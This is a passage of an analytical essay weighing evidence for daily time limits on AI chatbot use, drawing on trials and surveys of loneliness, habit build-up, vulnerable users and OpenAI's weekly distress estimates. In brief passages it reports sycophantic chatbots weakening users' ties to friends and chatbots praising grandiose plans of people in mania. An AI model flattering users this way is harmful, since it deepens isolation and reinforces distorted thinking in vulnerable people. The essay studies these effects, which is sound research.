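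| Fang and colleagues, heaviest user | 27.65 minutes a day for 28 days | 774 minutes | 6.5 |

A teenager who reached the daily limit every day for four weeks would total 3,360 minutes, or 56 hours. Kirk and colleagues studied amounts of use equal to 3% to 6% of that total. Even the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than a quarter of the daily limit. Both trials also studied adults, while California's limits are for children.

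Chatbot researchers have good data on use far below any proposed limit, but almost none on use near it. The noise surveys had the opposite gap, with too few workers whose exposure was below the eventual limit.

Extending the curve upwards is no solution. Suppose that loneliness, on a 100-point scale, rises in a straight line by 0.05 points for every daily minute (t). Now suppose instead that it levels off, following

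rise in loneliness = 2.5 × (1 − e^(−t/40))

| Minutes a day | Straight line | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 28 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 120 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| 240 | 12.0 | 2.5 |

No realistic trial could distinguish these two curves at up to 28 minutes of use. At two hours, one predicts two and a half times as much harm as the other, and their predictions for the effect of a limit differ even more. Cutting someone's use from four hours to two would lower loneliness by 6 points if the straight line is right, and by about 0.1 if the other curve is. Harm could also stay flat until 90 minutes and then rise steeply, and none of the trials in the table would have detected that rise.

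No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to different numbers of minutes of AI use a day. The closest is the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which 625 ChatGPT users were paid to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness slightly, but people who normally spent more minutes a day with AI gained no more from it than light users did, whereas a simple dose-response relation would predict that they gained more. Participants estimated those minutes themselves, and errors in such estimates can hide a real trend.

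A trial that varied daily minutes of use would probably have to recruit people who already talk to chatbots for several hours a day, because asking light users to spend four hours a day with a companion would be hard to justify, and few would do it. Researchers could ask heavy users to carry on as usual or to cut down to two hours, one hour or 30 minutes a day, and use software on their devices to record their actual use. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.1 between any two groups, they would need about 1,570 people in each, or nearly 6,300 altogether. That is about three times the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long study, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a trial that large.

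## Whether effects build up or appear late

A trial that randomised daily minutes would show what a few weeks of heavy use does, but a limit has to protect people who may talk to chatbots for years. How well a short trial's result applies to them depends on how long each day's effect lasts.

A single conversation can do harm, for example if a flattering chatbot talks someone out of an apology. Harm can also build up, with each day adding a little to what remains from the days before. This may be why people in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder at parting over the four weeks. Other effects are latent, meaning they appear only some time after the exposure that caused them, as with asbestos cancers, which usually appear decades after a worker breathed in the dust. A teenager who confides mostly in a chatbot could likewise seem well at 15 and find it hard to make friends at 20, although nobody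 has yet shown this.

### A model of build-up and recovery

Suppose that each day of chatbot use adds one unit of some effect, and that a fixed fraction of the total fades before the next day. If r is the fraction that remains, then

total today = r × total yesterday + 1

The total rises until the amount that fades each day equals the amount added, and then stays at

plateau = 1 / (1 − r)

If half the effect fades in a day, r is 0.5, and the total rises from 1 daily dose to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. If half takes seven days to fade, r is about 0.906, and the total levels off at about 10.6 daily doses.

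| Time for half the effect to fade (half-life) | Plateau, in daily doses | Time to reach 90% of the plateau | Share left after 14 days without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 3 days | Almost none |
| 7 days | 10.6 | 23 days | 25% |
| 30 days | 43.8 | 100 days | 72% |
| 1 year | 527 | 3.3 years | 97% |
| No recovery | None | Never | 100% |

The best kind of limit depends on the half-life. Suppose two people each spend 14 hours a week with a chatbot, one for two hours every day and the other for seven hours each on Saturday and Sunday. With a one-day half-life, the weekend user's total peaks about 2.6 times as high as the daily user's, so a daily limit would work better than a weekly allowance, which treats the two users alike. With a seven-day half-life, the weekend user's peak is only 26% higher, so a weekly allowance protects people almost as well as a daily limit and leaves them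 freer to choose their days.

With a one-year half-life, the two peaks differ by 0.5%. The bigger problem in that case is that the effect keeps building for years even in someone who never exceeds two hours a day. A daily limit could work, but the regulator would have to base it on the level at which the total stops rising. If people never recover, the total never levels off, and only a lifetime limit can cap it.

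The half-life also determines how much of the eventual effect a four-week trial can detect. By day 28, the total has reached 94% of its plateau if the half-life is seven days, but only 5% if it is a year. Kirk and colleagues' results ruled out an average drop in emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations after a month with a warm chatbot. If a drop of that size were only 5% of the eventual effect, the full drop could be nearly one standard deviation.

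The model also gives a rough check on toxicologists' default factor of 10 for short studies. If harm is proportional to the total, the correct factor in the invented eight-week experiment that led to a limit of 36 seconds a day would be about 1.4 for an effect with a half-life of 30 days and 9.9 for one with a half-life of a year. The default is therefore about right for the slower-fading effect but much too cautious for the other.

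### How quickly a social media habit fades

There seems to be no published half-life for any effect of chatbots, but economists have estimated one for the habit of using social media. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and paid a random quarter of them to cut their phone use of six services, including Facebook and YouTube, for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

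Their model of habit is almost the same as the one above. They estimate that about 30% of a habit survives each three-week period, which implies a half-life of about 12 days and a plateau of about 18 daily doses. Actual use returned more slowly than this half-life implies because using an app less also weakens the habit of using it.

The estimate is fragile because it depends on how those three differences shrink. If the last difference had been 10 minutes instead of 12, the half-life would have been about 9 days, and if it had been 14 minutes, about 16 days. The estimate also describes how long people keep wanting to use an app, and any harm from using it could fade faster or slower. But it makes a recovery time of weeks plausible for chatbot habits, and a daily limit that ignores the previous week's use would fit such habits poorly.

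### Comfort that fades before the harm

A chatbot could have a short-lived benefit and a longer-lasting harmful effect. Suppose each day's conversation lowers loneliness by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and this relief has a half-life of one day. Suppose it also raises loneliness by 0.2 points, perhaps because the user calls a friend less often, and this harm has a half-life of 30 days.

| Day | Relief | Lasting harm | Net change in loneliness |
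|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 7 | −4.0 | +1.3 | −2.7 |
| 28 | −4.0 | +4.2 | +0.2 |
| 180 | −4.0 | +8.6 | +4.6 |

A one-week trial of this chatbot would show a benefit, a four-week trial would show no effect and a six-month trial would show harm. Real studies have found roughly this order. De Freitas and colleagues found relief over a week, Guingrich and Graziano found no average effect after three weeks, and Folk and Dunn found that heavier social use predicted more emotional isolation four months later. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that feeling good in the moment doesn't make chatbots "great over the long term". But the order could easily be a coincidence, because the three studies used different chatbots, people and questionnaires, and the longest was not randomised.

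A two-week trial of quitting the invented chatbot would also be misleading, because researchers would conclude that quitting makes people lonelier. If a user stopped on day 180, the relief would vanish within days and most of the harm would remain. Two weeks later, the user would be 6.2 points lonelier than before ever using the chatbot, compared with 4.7 for someone who carried on.

Effects that took years to build up may not reverse in weeks, if they reverse at all, so short trials of quitting can mislead. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a short trial could lead researchers to recommend cigarettes for staying calm and slim. Long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, forget very little if they stop for a week,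 but that doesn't mean the app taught them very little.

### Two weeks without AI

In the best experiment on established users, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants in mid-2026. All had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. The researchers randomly assigned 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. The one-day break gave the comparison group a similar task, so that fewer people would guess the purpose or drop out.

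A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The researchers had to rely on what people told them about using other assistants on a phone.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |
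| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Mood and general psychological well-being did not change significantly. In short daily surveys, the group on the longer break also reported more social interactions, and its lead in both interactions and time spent socialising grew over the fortnight. This is some evidence of a gradual effect, although people may have needed a few days to make plans.

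Participants' accounts suggest that AI use had displaced some contact with people. About 19% of the comments from the longer-break group described seeking more contact, and about 8% described asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, so the average probably combines a noticeable effect on some people with none on many others.

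The drop from −0.10 to −0.16 does not show that the benefit grew after the break, because the first number averages several surveys during the two weeks and the second comes from one later survey that only 442 people answered. People in the longer-break group also said they were still using AI less at that point. If so, their lower loneliness may reflect continuing low use more than a lasting effect of the break. But ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use between the groups, so this explanation remains uncertain.

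There are other reasons to be cautious about the trial's results. People on the longer break could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for those on the one-day break, and everyone knew which break they were on. About 86% of the longer-break group finished the main study, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers also chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and statistically significant results much smaller than the effect a trial was designed to detect tend to overstate the true effect. OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design or analysis.

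The trial is also weak evidence about emotionally engaging use. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The result therefore applies more to the programmer than to the widower in the earlier example of weighted minutes. It still suggests that weighting practical help at only 0.1 could be a mistake if the endpoint is time with other people, because asking a chatbot for a recipe can replace a call to one's mother.

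### Why older accounts might matter

Zhao and colleagues also checked who benefited most from the longer break. The number of minutes people normally spent with AI each day made no difference (p = 0.965), but the age of their ChatGPT account did (p = 0.021). The estimated fall in loneliness was about 0.21 standard deviations for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and almost zero for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average.

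This may not mean that harm accumulates over the years, because harm that grew with total use should depend on daily minutes as well as months. Someone who uses ChatGPT for two hours a day builds up 730 hours in a year, while someone who uses it for 15 minutes a day builds up about 180 hours in two years. But people probably recall the age of their account more accurately than their daily minutes, so a link with minutes would be harder to detect.

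The build-up model also cannot easily explain both a strong effect of account age and quick relief from a break. If the accumulated effect has a half-life of seven days, a two-month-old account would already be within 1% of the plateau, so further years should add almost nothing. Account age can matter over years only if recovery takes many months, but then a two-week break should remove very little of the harm.

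Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over time. On this account, someone who has used ChatGPT for three years has stopped asking colleagues for help in more situations than a newer user has, so quitting restores more contact. The habit builds up, but the lost contact returns soon after use stops. This explanation fits the results better than a slow build-up of harm does. If it is right, limits on current use would help even people with years of exposure.

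People who joined ChatGPT soon after its launch may also be more likely than later users to work remotely or to have jobs that a chatbot can help with, so they may gain more from having a reason to talk to colleagues. The researchers randomised who took the longer break but could not randomise who had an old account. To separate the explanations, a trial would have to assign newcomers to use AI for different numbers of months before a break.

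### Turning to AI for support

Choosing the same confidant can also become a habit over time. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make similar later choices more likely. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, mentions being upset and gets a kind reply is more likely to go back to it the next time they are upset.

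Their main evidence comes from the 981-person trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Over 28 days, preference for people fell by 10.3% in the group assigned to personal topics and by 5.4% in the group that could discuss anything. Preference for AI rose by 11.6% and 9.5% in the same two groups. Neither preference changed much among people assigned to impersonal topics.

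Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the difference between the groups is better evidence than a survey of people who already confide in chatbots. The result also agrees with the three-week sycophancy study, in which flattery weakened people's preference for friends and family. However, two measurements a month apart can't show whether the preference shifted a little every day or all at once after the first good conversation. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do, and their evidence would be much stronger if they had found that participants called their friends less.

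They want regulators to look at how a person's use changes over time instead of at separate sessions. Their proposals include a notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support, prompts to talk to friends or family, and a cap on how much the chatbot remembers between emotional conversations. None of these limits hours of use. If the danger is a gradual change in whom people turn to, a two-hour limit would do little for someone who confides in a chatbot for five minutes every evening.

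### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used the companion app Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used chatbots more intensely in the first survey tended to use them more for companionship a year later (0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier intensity) and to confide in them more (0.28). The measure of intensity included more than time, such as whether people would be sorry to lose their chatbots.

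Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being, but the researchers found small indirect links of −0.02 to −0.03. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the second survey had slightly lower well-being. Through these links, a person one standard deviation above average in early use would be at about the 49th percentile of well-being a year later instead of the 50th.

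Part of the link ran through time with other people. Researchers estimate such a route with mediation analysis, which multiplies the association at each step. For intensity, the steps were

−0.17 (chatbot use and in-person time) × 0.14 (in-person time and well-being) ≈ −0.02

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, less in-person contact accounts for a little over a quarter of the association between current intensity and lower well-being (about 0.02 of 0.08), although they conclude that it is the main explanation. The remaining association (−0.06) was not statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.074), but it was among the 331 people who still used chatbots (−0.11, p = 0.009).

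Mediation analysis also can't establish the order of events, because the second survey measured later chatbot use, in-person time and well-being together. Losing a job that spring, for example, could have changed all three. The well-being measure overlaps with in-person time as well, since three of its six questions were about loneliness, belonging and social support. Those would tend to improve with in-person contact even if the rest of a person's life did not.

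A further analysis counts somewhat against a slow build-up. The researchers had no data on use between the surveys, so they simulated it by mixing each person's early and late answers. The link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to early use. This fits a short-lived effect better than one that lasted for years, which should depend on early use too. But the same pattern would appear if people chatted more because they felt bad at the time.

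Dropout makes the results harder to apply to a limit. Nearly 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for these differences with a statistical model of who returned, but the model can't correct for differences they did not measure. If some of the missing heavy users had become much better or worse off, the study would not show it.

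The evidence for displacement is therefore moderate for practical use of AI and weaker for companionship. Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment, but with practical users, and the Character.AI study of companion users is only observational. Guingrich and Graziano found no harm to social health from about ten minutes of Replika a day, but they note that participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial socialised slightly less by the end. That trial had no chatbot-free group, so people who weren't using chatbots may also have socialised less that month. Adding ten minutes of conversation may displace very little, while removing an established habit frees much more time.

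Studies of individuals may also underestimate displacement across a society. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. A person who gives up AI for a trial can still phone friends who have time to talk. If most of those friends spent their evenings with chatbots, the same break would probably do less good.

### Following people for long enough

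None of these studies could rule out a latent effect. In the closest thing to a delayed result, people who took the longer break from AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after the break ended, but not when it ended. Zhao and colleagues think such changes may take time to develop. Because there was only one later survey, the changes could also be due to chance or to who answered it.

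Researchers looking for a latent effect would have to keep following people after their exposure ended. Harm that builds up should grow during use and fade afterwards, while a latent effect could appear in someone who had deleted the app a year earlier. The 108 people in the Character.AI study who had stopped using the app would be especially informative. The main analysis counted their later use as zero, which is reasonable for studying current use. But if some of them had a latent harm, this would make non-users look worse off and hide the connection with past use.

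Two surveys are too few to tell these patterns apart. A better design would randomly assign people to low or high use for a few months, measuring them monthly, and then follow them up every six months for several years. It would also record how much they used any chatbot throughout. Without those records, the comparison would weaken as people in the low-use group took up chatbots and people in the high-use group gave them up.

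To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a study would need 1,570 people in each group to finish. If dropout matched the Character.AI study's, researchers would have to start with about 4,200 per group. If the same share left every year for three years, they would need more than 30,000 per group. Recruiting through schools or doctors' surgeries, where people are easier to find again, would probably cost less than recruiting that many people online.

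Even with perfect follow-up, the product would change during the study. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital addiction*, 2026) caution that their social media experiment dates from 2020, before short videos became so common. Chatbots change faster than social media. Zhang and colleagues could not find out how Character.AI had altered its models between their surveys, so they can't tell whether a user's habits changed because of time or an update. The same problem affects account age in the ChatGPT trial, since people with the oldest accounts had also used the oldest models.

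In a study lasting years, it would be more practical to track changes to the models than to give participants one that never changes. Kirk and colleagues used a fixed model for a month, but after three years few people would want to use it, and the results would describe a chatbot that nobody else had. To track the changes, companies could record which version each person used and when, and keep old versions so that outsiders can test them for sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Researchers in 2036 could then work out what today's teenagers had been exposed to.

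## Whether some users need much lower limits

Two people with the same exposure can react differently, so a regulator would have difficulty setting a limit even with a complete record of what today's teenagers were exposed to. Toxicologists usually divide a limit by 10 to allow for people who are more sensitive than average. This works if the differences between people are modest and a higher dose is worse for everyone, but chatbot users may not meet either condition.

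### What a factor of ten covers

Suppose a typical user of a companion chatbot begins to suffer harm at 240 minutes a day, and a panel sets the limit at a tenth of that, 24 minutes. The number of people harmed even within the limit depends on how widely individual thresholds vary. The figures below are based on a lognormal distribution of thresholds (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), which toxicologists often use to model sensitivity.

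| Range containing about two-thirds of people's thresholds | Share harmed at 24 minutes a day | Limit that would fail only 1 person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 to 480 minutes | 0.04% | 28 minutes |
| 80 to 720 minutes | 1.8% | 8 minutes |
| 60 to 960 minutes | 4.8% | 3 minutes |

With the widest spread, a panel that wanted to protect nearly everyone would have to limit all users to three minutes a day, including those who could talk for four hours without harm.

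Regulators can instead give a sensitive group its own limit. US radiation rules allow adult workers 50 millisieverts a year and workers under 18 a tenth of that. If a worker declares her pregnancy in writing, her employer must limit the fetus's dose to 5 millisieverts over the whole pregnancy. These rules are workable because age and pregnancy are easy to establish and nobody benefits from a higher dose of radiation at work.

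A chatbot might help one person and harm another at the same dose. If an hour a day made half of users 3 points lonelier and the other half 3 points less lonely, the average effect would be zero. A ten-minute cap would protect the first group but take away the second group's relief, and no safety factor could avoid this tradeoff. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), a study of different kinds of AI companionship, cites research in which the effects varied with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

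### Lonely users in three countries

Researchers have studied loneliness more than any other trait, and their results conflict. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. They scored 0.48 lower on well-being than other users with the same intensity of use, and the gap was wider among intensive users.

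That sounds like evidence for limiting companionship use, but the published coefficients suggest otherwise. Among people with other main purposes, well-being rose by 0.30 for each standard deviation of intensity. For companionship users, the slope was

0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01

Companionship users therefore reported about the same well-being regardless of how intensively they used chatbots. The gap between them and other users widened with intensity because the other users reported higher well-being when they used chatbots more intensively. As in the year-long study, intensity includes more than hours of use.

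Companionship users' well-being was more strongly associated with how much they confided in the chatbot. It was about 0.30 lower for each standard deviation increase in self-disclosure. Disclosure may do harm, or people in trouble may have more to disclose. Neither this association nor the previous one was significant when the researchers identified companionship users by how they described their chatbots instead of by their stated main purpose.

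A Japanese survey found a more favourable pattern. Chiba University's *対話型「AIコンパニオン」の利用が主観的ウェルビーイングを高める可能性* (2026), a press release on research led by Atsushi Nakagomi, covers about 14,000 adults, of whom fewer than 300 used companion apps. Those users rated their life satisfaction, happiness and sense of purpose higher than people who used no AI, but by less than half a point on scales from 0 to 10. People who used AI only for tasks such as searching showed no clear difference. The positive link was strongest among the loneliest people, and stronger for people with moderate contact with friends than for those with very little or a great deal.

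A panel that saw only the American survey might set a lower limit for people who turn to chatbots for company, while one that saw only the Japanese survey might exempt lonely people from limits altogether.

The two results could both be right, because the surveys compared companion users with different people. Suppose lonely people rate their lives at 5.0 out of 10 if they use no chatbot and 5.4 if they use one for company, while people who use one for games and stories, few of whom are lonely, rate theirs at 6.5. The Japanese survey would compare 5.4 with 5.0 and find a benefit. The American survey included only chatbot users, so it would compare 5.4 with 6.5 and find a deficit.

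In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, 168 of whom used AI for company. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, users scored about 1.2 points lower than non-users. The difference was 1.6 points for people with relatively few family and friends to rely on and 0.7 for people with relatively many. But among users, those who were more dependent on the chatbot were lonelier, even at the same frequency of use. Chatbots might comfort most lonely people but leave a dependent minority worse off, or the loneliest people might have been the most likely to become dependent.

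National culture is a less convincing explanation for the conflict. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. When the researchers compared people at a single point in time, those who asked ChatGPT for advice tended to be lonelier and, through that, to have lower well-being, but the link did not hold over the six months. The companion survey would have missed many such people, because it counted only users of companion apps.

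Chance could also explain part of the Japanese result. The survey included few companion users at each level of loneliness, and Chiba University warns that its estimates of who benefits most are uncertain. All of these surveys provide better evidence about who uses chatbots for company than about how an extra hour affects them.

### Few friends and anxious attachment

People with few friends are more likely to seek company from a chatbot, but it is less clear that they are more affected by it. In the Character.AI survey, the gap in well-being between companionship users and others was about the same whatever the size of their social networks. People with few close ties had lower well-being overall, but among them, each standard deviation of intensity was associated with well-being about 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 among people with many ties. Stanford University (2026), where most of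 the researchers work, summarised the study as linking intense use among people with smaller networks to poor well-being, which is misleading about intensity.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Their model, which included neuroticism, social network size and problematic use, explained about half of the variation in loneliness. A regulator who limited hours would be relying on a measure that did little to identify the lonely users in this survey.

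Some evidence links attachment anxiety, the fear that people one cares about will leave or stop caring, to dependence on chatbots. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 users of AI companions in China for *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. The more a chatbot satisfied needs such as feeling accepted, the more dependent people tended to be, and this link was steeper among people with high attachment anxiety.

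Loneliness strengthened the link between satisfaction and dependence by a similar amount. One standard deviation more satisfaction went with 0.23 standard deviations more dependence in less lonely people and 0.41 in lonelier ones. However, allowing the link to vary with loneliness explained less than 1% of the variation in dependence. The effect was also not significant among users of the five dedicated companion platforms, where a particular danger to lonely people should be easiest to detect. These results might justify asking anxious or lonely users how they are getting on, but they are far too weak to justify a separate time limit.

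### Adolescents and people with a history of psychosis

Lawmakers have already set lower limits for adolescents, but there is little direct evidence on how sensitive adolescents are to exposure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The survey shows that some teenagers are exposed, but not that they are more sensitive than adults. The main trials that measured chatbot users' social and emotional health recruited adults. Stricter limits for minors therefore rest mostly on precaution and on minors' limited ability to consent. These may be good reasons, but they don't show whether the limit should be half the adult one or a tenth of it.

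A history of psychosis or mania is the most plausible reason for a much lower limit. Psychosis disturbs a person's sense of what is real, and mania can bring grandiose ideas, unusual energy and a reduced need for sleep. A chatbot that praises a grandiose plan at three in the morning could strengthen the person's belief in it and keep them awake. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that experts warn chatbots can reinforce harmful thinking, particularly in people with a history of mental health problems.

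The mechanism is credible, but researchers would need to know how risk changes with exposure before they could use it to set a limit. A diagnosis alone wouldn't be enough to set one, because a person who becomes manic may need to stop late-night conversations altogether, while someone with the same diagnosis who has been well for ten years may need no restriction.

Families who have sued chatbot companies over deaths describe people of different ages with different difficulties. So few cases can't establish which trait raised the risk, or by how much.

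### Motives and problematic use a year later

People's reasons for using AI may be a better warning sign of problematic use than who they are. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 American adults a year after asking why they used AI. The study counted use as problematic if people found it hard to control and it interfered with the rest of their lives.

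People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI reported more problematic use a year later. The standardised links were 0.33 for social motives, 0.31 for escape, 0.29 for entertainment and 0.20 for practical purposes. These are too close together to rank. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link for social motives and 52% of the link for escape, while how often people used AI accounted for only 22% and 17%.

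This favours looking at purpose over counting hours, but the comparison is partly circular. The questionnaire on problematic use includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, so people who use it to manage their feelings will tend to score higher. Suh and colleagues also measured purpose and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Among equally motivated people, more frequent users still reported more problems.

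Loneliness, impulsivity and an existing mental health condition did not predict problematic use. Suh and colleagues call that result inconclusive because the sample was so small. It is also doubtful because the 35 people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition than those who stayed. Of the 114 people in the final sample, only three were under 26 and only seven scored above the midpoint for problematic use. The study therefore compares people who have few problems with people who have slightly more, but a lower limit would be meant for people with severe problems.

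The participants came from an earlier experiment in which some had used a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks to discuss social and emotional matters. A year later, those users did not differ significantly from the comparison group in problematic use or loneliness after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. This is mild evidence that a few weeks of light use have no large, lasting effect on most adults.

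### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports the shares, and Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of them into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, they come to:

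| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Anthropic's newer figure of 0.076% for severe risk of distorted beliefs isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

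OpenAI's figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 3 people in 1,000 worldwide, so 800 million people chosen at random would include about 2.4 million who have it. Some of them would show symptoms in any given week, whether or not they used a chatbot. OpenAI made a similar point when it called mental ill-health "universally present in human societies".

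But the figures don't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. If it had caused or worsened a tenth of the possible cases of psychosis and mania, it would have affected 56,000 people a week, and the published share would still be 0.07%. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow people from before they started using it.

Changes to the model could provide a better test. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says an update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. If OpenAI gave such an update to a random half of users a month early, outside researchers could check whether fewer people in that half went on to have a crisis.

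Detecting rare problems is also difficult. Suppose 0.05% of users had suicidal plans, and OpenAI's software detected all of them but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users. OpenAI would report a share of about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the people flagged would not have suicidal plans. The software could also miss people, since someone can be in danger without mentioning it to a chatbot.

Even if every estimate were accurate, a general hour limit would be a poorly targeted way to protect these users. A limit strict enough for the 0.07% with possible psychosis or mania would also restrict about 1,400 other people for each of them.

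### Isolation, lost sleep and social media

Susceptibility also depends on what else is happening in a person's life. Cumulative risk assessment tries to account for this, most simply with the hazard index, which divides each exposure by its own limit and adds the results. Here is what it might look like for one chatbot user, with invented limits:

| Stressor | Level | Limit | Fraction of limit |
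|---|---|---|---|
| Two companion chatbots | 40 + 20 minutes a day | 120 minutes | 0.5 |
| Social media | 90 minutes a day | 180 minutes | 0.5 |
| Lost sleep | 1 hour a night | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| Isolation | 2 days a week without company | 5 days | 0.4 |
| **Hazard index** | | | **1.9** |

Each stressor is within its limit, but the total is well above 1. Adding the minutes from the two chatbots is the easiest step to defend, if they behave similarly and something on the user's phone can count both. The other limits would all have to refer to the same endpoint. If that endpoint were loneliness, researchers would need to know how much lost sleep makes people lonely rather than how much makes them unsafe to drive.

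The stressors also affect one another. If the user loses an hour's sleep because of a late conversation, ending it earlier lowers two fractions. Treating them as separate exposures would understate the benefit.

Adding also fails when stressors multiply one another's effects. Smoking and asbestos, for example, cause much more lung cancer together than the sum of what each causes alone. Suppose a person has a 2% yearly risk of serious depression. Isolation alone would double it, poor sleep alone would triple it, and heavy chatbot use alone would double it again:

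Adding the extra risks: 2% + 2% + 4% + 2% = 10%

Multiplying the risks: 2% × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24%

Giving up the chatbot lowers this person's risk by 2 percentage points if the risks add, and by 12 if they multiply. For someone with no other stressors, it would lower the risk by only 2 points either way. If the risks multiply, that would be a strong argument for stricter limits on people who are already isolated and sleeping badly.

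The argument reverses if the chatbot offsets another stressor. Someone whose isolation scores 0.8 and whose chatbot use scores 0.3 has an index of 1.1. If the conversations halve the effect of the isolation, the true burden is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Stopping the conversations would lower the index to 0.8, apparently within the safe range, but raise the true burden from 0.7 to 0.8.

The Character.AI survey offers a hint of such offsetting. Compared with the average user, people with social networks one standard deviation smaller scored 0.51 lower for well-being, and people who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively scored 0.25 higher. Adding these differences would put someone with both characteristics 0.26 below average, but Zhang and colleagues' model puts the figure at 0.15. Because the survey was observational, chatbots may not have caused the difference. To choose between adding,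 multiplying and subtracting, an assessor would need trials that recruited isolated people and varied their chatbot use.

### Personalised limits and the data they need

A personalised limit would avoid restricting 1,400 people to protect one, but someone would have to identify that person. Suh and colleagues note that companies could use their logs to infer how often people use AI and what they use it for. A company could then lower the limit for someone who had begun to discuss their feelings every night, but it would in effect be keeping a psychological file on every user, including those who needed no protection.

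Such a system would make many mistakes. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, and software correctly identifies 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 40,000 vulnerable people and 95,000 others, so about 70% of the people given a lower limit would not need it. At OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania, software that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of other users would flag 630 of those million people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake.

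A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only suggests a break, but much more if it cuts someone off, particularly if a lonely person loses company because software has classed them as lonely. The surveys from Japan and Guangzhou give some reason to think that lonely people benefit most from chatbots. Users might also stop admitting to sadness if they learned that it shortened their conversations, which would make it harder for the chatbot to refer them to help.

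The radiation rules suggest a less intrusive approach. A pregnant worker can decide whether to declare her pregnancy, and the stricter limit for the fetus applies only if she does. Chatbot users could similarly choose a lower limit without explaining why, so companies would not need to infer anything about their health.

Voluntary limits would miss many people at risk, especially those who don't recognise that they are becoming ill. Someone with bipolar disorder could partly solve this by choosing stricter settings while well, perhaps with a doctor or relative, and adding a delay before anyone could relax them. The company would need to store only the setting, not the diagnosis. This is the best justified kind of personalised limit at present, because the person who would be harmed by a mistake has agreed to the rule in advance.

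## Whether time limits would reduce harm in practice

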